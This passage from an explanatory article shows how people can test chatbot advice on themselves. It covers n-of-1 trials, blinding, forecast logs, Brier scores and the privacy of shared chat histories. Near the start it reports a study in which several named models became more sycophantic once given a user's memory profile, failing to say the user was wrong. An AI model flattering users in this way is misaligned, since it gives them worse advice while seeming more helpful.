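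The researchers then gave these histories to five AI models, along with ten questions about personal conflicts. They had adapted the questions from Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and each question ended with something like "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile, a summary of what the conversation revealed about the student. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

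| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

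The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them long conversations unrelated to any user. The students hadn't asked these questions themselves, and another AI model scored the answers, agreeing with the majority of human raters about four times in five. But the experiment shows that some models give different advice once they have a user's history, and GPT-5.1's results show that this isn't inevitable.

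In a long trial, a chatbot like the first three could become more flattering from month to month. The user's ratings might then rise while the advice got worse. The chatbot's memory can also carry information from one condition to the other. If the sleeper tells the chatbot on Monday that her week without it was miserable, it may answer differently all week.

She can fix this by switching the memory off, starting a new conversation each time and pasting in the same short description of herself. She would then be testing an advisor with no memory of her earlier conversations, which may be better or worse than the one she normally uses. To find out whether the memory helps, she could compare two accounts on the same model, one with memory on and one with it off.

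### New models and high hopes

Companies also change their models while a trial is running. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about trials of AI noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches both groups of an ordinary trial at once, the comparison stays fair but describes a changing product. In an n-of-1 trial that compares weeks with and without AI, the update affects only the weeks with AI. If it comes halfway through, the average combines the effects of two versions of the model and may not be accurate for either.

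Short pairs limit how much of the data a model update can affect, because an update can fall inside only one pair. Some companies let software developers request a dated version of a model, which is safer than using the ordinary app. At the least, the user should note the model's name every time, so she can compare the pairs before and after a change.

People may also do better with AI because they expect to. Thomas Kosch and colleagues tested this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) with a sham AI, the equivalent of a placebo tablet. They told people that an AI would support them while they solved word puzzles, although there was no AI. Participants expected to do better with the supposed help and still believed in it afterwards. Those with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this correlation may arise because people who are good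 at puzzles expect more of themselves.

Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) then tried to lower people's expectations. They told participants that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance at telling letters apart, though again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they heard, and they did somewhat better with the sham AI than without it. Users therefore probably can't remove the effect by reminding themselves to be sceptical. Both experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show how much expectation adds to the results of a week of following advice.

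Expectation matters most when someone testing a chatbot's sleep advice wants to know whether the advice itself was good or a leaflet would have done as well. She will know she is using a chatbot, but she doesn't have to know which one.

### Which questions suit the design

A question suits an n-of-1 trial if it comes up often, the result of the advice appears soon, and one answer doesn't change the situation for the next one.

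| Question | How often it comes up | When the result appears | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should I answer this email? | Daily | Within days | The user picks up phrases from earlier drafts |
| How should I study this topic? | Several times a week | Within days | A good method stays with her |
| What should we eat this week? | Weekly | Within the week | Favourite recipes return in other weeks |
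| How do I make up with my brother? | A few times a year | Within weeks | Each quarrel changes the next |
| Should I leave my job, or my marriage? | Perhaps once | After years | She can't go back and try the other choice |

The obstacles in the first three rows are manageable. They mostly make two advisors look more alike than they are, so a clear difference is still informative. Randomly assigning the advisors more times would not help with the obstacle in the last row.

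A person can sometimes test one piece of advice even when she can't test the advisor. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes using an AI model to suggest what might help a particular patient, then checking the suggestion with an n-of-1 trial, at least when the stakes or the model's uncertainty are high. The sleeper's 16-week trial was of this kind. A good result would show that the plan works for her, but very little about whether to trust the chatbot's next answer.

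The proposal works for treatments that a patient can start and stop. Many high-stakes decisions can't be started and stopped this way, but a person can sometimes test a reason behind one. If a chatbot tells a woman to leave her job because the commute is exhausting her, she could work from home on randomly chosen days and record how tired she is each evening. If working from home makes no difference, she has one less reason to resign.

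### A blinded trial of two advisors

Suppose a nursing student wants to know which of two chatbots gives her better advice on how to study anatomy. She lists 64 topics from her textbook and groups them into 32 pairs of similar difficulty, such as the bones of the hand and the bones of the foot. Each evening she studies one pair, spending half an hour on each topic. She randomises by topic, tossing a coin to decide which chatbot advises her on the first and using the other for the second.

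A friend handles the chatbots so that she doesn't know which is which. He sends both the same request, in a new conversation with memory switched off, for a plan of five numbered steps in at most 150 words. He removes anything that identifies the chatbot, gives her the plans and keeps the record of the coin tosses from her until the end. He limits the length because chatbots often differ in how much they write, and she might recognise one by its style.

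Three days after studying a topic, she answers 20 questions on it from a published question bank and marks her answers with the answer key. The difference between the two scores is the result for that pair. If she ignored a plan or gave up halfway, she still takes the quiz and counts the score for the chatbot that wrote the plan, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires.

The formula in the previous section gives the number of pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points and she wants to detect an average advantage of 8, then *d* is 0.5 and she needs about 32 pairs, which takes between six and seven weeks at five evenings a week. Most of the spread comes from which questions she happens to get, so quizzes of 40 questions would reduce the standard deviation to about 12.5 and the number of pairs to about 19, or four weeks.

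Each evening she also guesses which plan came from which chatbot. If she is right in 22 or more of the 32 pairs, which would happen by luck in only about one trial in 40, the blinding has probably failed, and the result might partly reflect her expectations.

Both chatbots may tell her to test herself from memory, and after a few evenings she may do so whatever the plan recommends. The scores will then be close, and she can choose the cheaper one. The trial can't show whether she would do just as well with no chatbot. To find out, she would need a third set of topics that she studies in her usual way, and she couldn't be blind to that condition.

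She can test her own judgment with almost no extra effort by rating each plan from 0 to 10 before she takes the quiz. At the end, she counts the pairs in which the plan she rated higher also led to the higher score. If the count is only about 16 of the 32 pairs, her ratings predicted the scores no better than a coin toss would.

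## A protocol for turning personal experience into usable data

The nursing student could run a fair comparison because her 64 topics were similar. Most people bring a chatbot varied problems, such as an unpaid invoice one week and a noisy neighbour the next, and can't sort them into matched pairs. They can still produce usable data if they write down the right things at the right time. Each of the eight steps in the protocol below removes a source of error but has a drawback.

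| Step | Error it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every consultation from the exported chat history, and sample from the list | Forgetting the failures | An evening or two |
| 2. Before asking, write down your own plan and its probability of success | Misremembering what you would have done without AI | A few minutes per decision |
| 3. Fix the outcome and the date | Choosing afterwards what counts as success | Unexpected benefits don't count |
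| 4. Where it is safe, toss a coin between your own plan and the chatbot's | Taking only the hardest or easiest problems to the chatbot | Often giving up the plan you prefer |
| 5. Save the advice word for word, with a prediction you can check | Remembering the advice as better or vaguer than it was | Keeping sensitive text |
| 6. Score the result from a record, or ask someone who doesn't know whose plan it was | Being generous to the plan you liked | A friend's time and some privacy |
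| 7. Count the unfinished cases | Dropping plans that were going badly | Both plans look less effective |
| 8. Share one row per decision in a common format | Having too few cases | Preparation, and a risk to privacy |

Keeping such a record may change how people handle their problems. But they keep it for both plans, so much of that effect cancels out in the comparison.

### The missing denominator

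Suppose a woman has taken a chatbot's advice 100 times and it worked 50 times. If she remembers 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures, she will recall 30 successes and 15 failures. Because she doesn't know how many times she tried the advice, she will honestly report that it worked 67% of the time. If it had worked only 30 times out of 100, she would recall 18 successes and 21 failures at the same rates, and report 46%.

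The best measurements show a milder bias than that. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021), 144 investors listed from memory the ten trades that had most affected their portfolios in the first half of 2020, then made the list again from their financial statements. They had forgotten 39.7% of the losing trades and 29.9% of the winning ones. At those rates, someone with equal numbers of wins and losses would remember a record of 54% wins. The investors also remembered individual trades as more profitable than they had been.

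Looking at the record helped temper investors' expectations. In another experiment with 366 investors, those who had just looked up how their two most important investments had done expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year. Those who had looked up only which sectors they had invested in expected to beat it by 9.2 points.

The stories people tell in public are much more selective. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the diet. After about six months, 93% of the reviewers reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of the trial's participants. If both groups had done equally well, people who lost that much would have to be about 35 times as likely to write a review as people who didn't. The true ratio is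 probably lower, because people who review a diet after six months have usually kept to it that long, and many people in a trial don't. Posts about how a chatbot cured someone's back pain still have the same weakness.

A chat history supplies the total number of consultations with that chatbot, which serves as the denominator. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive and leaves out deleted chats. Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces can't export their histories themselves. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can export their own chats only if an owner of the organisation's account allows it. That export omits the contents of uploaded files, so it would include a chatbot's comments on a contract but not the contract.

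If she finds 400 requests for advice, she can draw 50 at random instead of reviewing them all, and mark each one as worked, failed or unknown. Suppose 20 worked, 15 failed and she can't tell about the other 15. The success rate in the sample is then between 40% and 70%, and random sampling adds as much as 14 points of uncertainty in either direction. If she ignored the unknown cases, she would report 57%, which sounds more precise than it is. Her verdicts on old advice still come from memory, so the other steps apply to decisions she hasn't made yet.

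### Writing down a plan before asking

For example, a freelance translator who often asks a chatbot how to deal with clients might have one who is three weeks late paying a €400 invoice. Before she opens the chatbot, she writes down that she would phone the client's accounts department. She gives this plan a 50% chance of success, meaning that the full amount reaches her bank account by Friday of the following week.

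She needs to write down her own plan because she may not be able to reconstruct it later. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, they tried to say where each idea had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. For example, someone who correctly identified the source of 95% of her own ideas would do so for only about half of the chatbot's. The participants also overestimated how well they had remembered.

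People who consult a chatbot and then carry out its advice in their own way are in much the same position. If the translator doesn't write down "phone accounts" before she asks, she may later believe she would have thought of the chatbot's idea herself, or credit the chatbot with her own idea.

She fixes the outcome in advance so that she can't choose a flattering one later. Suppose a useless sleep plan has a 30% chance of seeming to help with each of four outcomes: sleep, mood, energy and concentration. If the four vary independently, the plan has a 76% chance of seeming to help with at least one. Doctors who run n-of-1 trials often don't specify a main outcome. Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues (2015), in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement*, cite a review of 100 reports of such trials, 79% of which didn't identify one.

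These two steps may make the chatbot look less useful than it normally is. Once the translator has described the problem and thought of a plan, she may not need to ask anyone. If she does ask, she is comparing the chatbot's advice with her own careful thinking, whereas she usually types a question in a hurry.

### The coin and the saved answer

Next, she tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she follows her own plan and doesn't consult the chatbot. If it lands heads, she asks the chatbot and follows its plan. She has to toss before reading any advice, because if the coin landed tails afterward, she couldn't forget a good idea she had already read.

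This time the coin lands heads. She starts a new conversation with memory switched off, because earlier chats could influence the answer without her knowing. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people and found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without being asked to. It also tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting traits. Someone who once mentioned a week of bad sleep might therefore get advice months later meant for a chronic insomniac.

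The chatbot suggests a two-line email with the invoice attached and a final date for payment. She copies the whole answer into her log, along with her question, the date and the name of the model. The answer's claim that "this usually works" is too vague to check, so she also asks how likely the client is to pay by that Friday, and the chatbot gives 80%. After reading the plan, she puts the chance at 90%.

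If the chatbot had suggested something harmful, such as threatening the client, she would have ignored it. The case would still count as a chatbot case, because bad plans are part of what she gets when she asks it for advice.

She can check her bank statement to see whether the client paid. Other outcomes, such as whether a client has accepted an apology, require judgement. For those, she can delete her own message from the bottom of the email and ask a friend who doesn't know whose plan she followed to judge the client's reply.

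### Twenty decisions from start to finish

Over ten weeks, the translator has 31 problems she would normally take to the chatbot. She keeps 11 out of the coin toss. Four concern her health or taxes, two concern a quarrel with her brother, and five have no result she could check by a particular date. The coin assigns ten of the other 20 to the chatbot and ten to her own plans.

She judges her forecasts with the Brier score. For each decision, she subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the probability she stated and squares the difference. The client paid on the Thursday, so her 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If he hadn't paid, it would have scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the decisions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

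| Plan assigned | Probability she stated | Decisions | Successes | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | 90% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| Chatbot's | 70% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.25 |
| Her own | 70% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49 = 0.85 |
| Her own | 30% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 |

Her Brier score is 2.90 / 10 = 0.29 for the chatbot's plans and 1.70 / 10 = 0.17 for her own. She could tell which of her own plans were likely to work, but she would have scored better on the chatbot's plans by writing 50% every time. She expected eight of its ten plans to succeed, and only six did. The chatbot's own forecasts were about as inaccurate, since it gave all ten plans an 80% chance and scored 0.28.

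The Brier score measures how accurate her forecasts were and is a poor guide to the quality of the plans. If she had followed ten hopeless plans and given each a 0% chance of success, she would have scored a perfect 0. The score is useful here because it suggests that the chatbot's answers make her too confident. Before asking, she gave her own plans for those ten problems an average 52% chance of success, and reading the chatbot's plans raised her average forecast to 80%. With only ten cases, though, the result could be chance. Even if her probabilities had been correct, six or fewer plans would have succeeded about one time in nine.

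She compares success rates to find out whether asking the chatbot helped. Six of the ten problems assigned to the chatbot ended well, and so did five of the ten assigned to her own plans. With 11 successes in all, this is the smallest possible gap between the two groups. The chatbot's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 33 points worse to 53 points better, so she has learned almost nothing about which plans are better.

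She never carried out two of the chatbot's plans, both of which involved awkward phone calls, and gave up on one of her own. All three count as failures because the client hadn't done what she wanted by the date she set. Leaving them out would have raised the success rate to 75% for the chatbot's plans and 56% for hers, nearly doubling the gap to 19 points.

At the end she exports her chat history, checks it against the log, and finds that she asked the chatbot about one of the problems the coin had assigned to her own plan. That problem stays in its assigned group, as in any intention-to-treat analysis. She also finds three requests for advice that she never logged, all from a week when a large job fell through. She can't add them to the comparison, but she should report them, because people may be most likely to skip the log when things are going badly.

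If asking the chatbot really raises her success rate from 50% to 80%, she would need about 72 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or eight months at her usual rate. If it raises the rate from 50% to 60%, she would need about 770 decisions, or more than seven years. Forty translators recording 20 decisions each would together have enough decisions in ten weeks.

### Decisions that should never depend on a coin

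A coin toss is acceptable only if she would be content to follow either plan, could undo a bad result within weeks and would bear most of the harm herself. The unpaid invoice meets these conditions because both plans are polite and the client owes the money anyway.

Chest pain and a changing mole are unsuitable for an experiment because a delay could do permanent harm. So is any plan to stop or change a prescribed medicine without a doctor. Patients in the statin trial stopped and restarted a drug in random order, but medical staff supervised them. Putting savings into a pension, resigning and leaving a marriage are unsuitable because they are hard to reverse. A parent shouldn't toss a coin over a child's treatment, nor a manager over whom to dismiss, because other people would bear the consequences without having agreed to it. An experiment is also unsuitable for someone who is in crisis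 or thinking about suicide, who needs help from a person.

She also shouldn't toss a coin when she has good reason to think one plan is better. Medical researchers call genuine uncertainty between two treatments equipoise, and without it they would knowingly give some patients the worse one.

University researchers have to justify such choices to an ethics board. A private person has no board, but she can show her list to a sensible friend and agree to drop anything the friend objects to. She should also decide in advance what would make her stop early, such as losing a client over a message the chatbot suggested.

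The rest of the protocol still works for decisions a person can't randomise. Someone considering a new job can write down her own view, save the chatbot's advice and predict how satisfied she will be in a year. She won't learn what would have happened if she had stayed, but over many such decisions she can find out whether the chatbot's predictions and her own tend to be right.

### Other people in the chat history

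The translator can consent to sharing her own data, but her chats may also reveal that one client is short of money and another is getting divorced, and neither client has consented. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. It cites the case of a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article.

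Deleting names isn't enough to keep people anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied chat histories from the same 1,057 people as Zaman and Hoque. They removed the messages in which a filter detected users describing themselves outright, then had an AI model guess each user's country from the rest. It was right for 95% of the users in India and 53% of those in Pakistan. Specific details can go further and reveal who someone is. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 published interviews with scientists to particular scientific works. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish their work, but a translator with an unusual pair of languages may not be much harder to find.

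She shouldn't rely on a chatbot to clean the file for her either. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on invented situations in which sharing would expose someone else. The right answer was always that sharing was inappropriate, but five of the models gave it less than 77% of the time. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a single missed detail could identify a client.

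It is safer to share no text at all. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop over a conversation, takes this approach for its private chat data and publishes only totals, with no messages or participant numbers. The translator can keep her log on her own computer and share one row for each decision:

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of problem | Late payment |
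| Coin toss | Chatbot |
| Model, with memory on or off | Name and version, off |
| Forecast for her own plan | 50% |
| Chatbot's own forecast | 80% |
| Forecast after reading the advice | 90% |
| Did she carry out the plan? | Yes |
| Time allowed | 10 days |
| Success by the date? | Yes |
| Anything that went wrong | No |

These columns are enough to repeat every calculation in her example. They leave out the client, the amount and the exact date. They also leave out the advice, so nobody else can judge whether it was good or why it failed. Researchers who need the text could ask to read it under an agreement not to identify anyone, a safeguard Zaman and Garimella recommend for shared chat data.

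She should also be careful with public links to conversations. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by accident, some of them with passport numbers and medical records. In the same study, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. The people mentioned in those conversations would probably consider them sensitive too.

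### Registering the plan and reporting the results

Before the first toss, the translator should write down how many decisions she will include, what will count as success, how she will treat unfinished cases and which comparison she will make. Researchers call this preregistration. She can file the plan on a public site such as AsPredicted, which Zindulka and colleagues used, or email it to a friend. Writing the plan takes about half an hour and keeps her from stopping as soon as the chatbot is ahead.

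Preregistration matters even more when people pool their results, because they may share them selectively. If half of all trials favour the chatbot, and people are twice as likely to share those as the others, 67% of the shared trials will favour it. If people register their trials when they start them, readers can see how many results are missing. Vohra and colleagues noted in 2015 that existing registries could accept n-of-1 trials, but few published ones had been registered.

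Reporting guidelines list what a reader needs to judge a study. Under the CENT 2015 checklist, a report should include the planned number and length of the treatment periods, whether their order was random, the results for each period and how the researchers dealt with carryover. It should also include which periods ended early and why, and what harm each treatment did. In the review that Vohra and colleagues cite, 64% of the reports had no information on whether harm had occurred.

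A companion guideline, SPENT, covers the plan of a trial. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* notes that SPENT and CENT use similar wording wherever possible, which makes it easier to compare what the researchers planned with what they did. Both assume that one patient repeatedly switches between treatments for the same condition. The translator's 20 decisions are all different, so she would have to adapt the checklist and report each decision as if it were a treatment period. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* covers a wider range of experiments on individuals, but states that it gives no advice on how to design them. A report that follows any of these checklists perfectly can still describe a poor trial.

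CREMAS is a 16-item checklist for reporting experience sampling studies. *A Systematic Review of Methods and Procedures Used in Ecological Momentary Assessments* introduced it after finding that studies of young people's diet and exercise often left out key information. *Smartphone-Delivered Ecological Momentary Interventions Based on Ecological Momentary Assessments* extends it to studies that also send people advice or encouragement by phone. Half of the studies in that review didn't report how many prompts people had answered, so readers can't tell whether people skipped the prompts that came at bad times.

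A trial of AI advice also needs a record of the model and version, whether its memory was on, the exact question, and whether the person followed the advice. Someone who tries to repeat the translator's trial a year later will probably be using a different model and will need to know what has changed.

Porcino and Vohra (2022), in *N-of-1 Trials, Their Reporting Guidelines, and the Advancement of Open Science Principles*, observe that most of what doctors learn from n-of-1 trials in ordinary care is lost because nobody publishes it. They propose a shared repository that people can search by condition and treatment. A repository for AI advice could be searched by type of problem and by model. Porcino and Vohra also warn that one person's data can identify her, especially if her condition is rare, and that it is sometimes wiser to offer the data on request than to publish them.

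### The strongest claim each design supports

People don't have to complete all eight steps to produce something useful, but they should limit their claims to what their design can support.

| Design | Strongest claim the translator could make | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | "A client paid after I sent the email the chatbot suggested" | Whether he would have paid anyway, and how often such emails fail |
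| Complete log | "Six of the ten times I asked, the client did what I wanted" | How many would have done so without the advice |
| Dated forecast | "I expected eight of the chatbot's ten plans to work, and six did" | Whether her own plans would have worked as well |
| Within-person randomisation | "With my clients, asking the chatbot raised my success rate by this much, give or take this much" | Whether it would do the same for anyone else, or with another model |
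| Pooled series | "For translators like these, asking raises the success rate by about 10 points on average, and by more for some than for others" | Whether people who join such a project resemble those who don't |

The claims for randomisation and pooling also hold only when there are enough decisions. The translator has only 20, so her result is too imprecise to use even though her design is sound. For now, her forecasts are the more informative part of her data.

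An anecdote can be enough to show that something can happen. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller and the user saves the conversation, she has shown that it can make that mistake, and the company should look into it without waiting for a trial. To say how often it happens, someone would have to count all the other times people asked about a dose.
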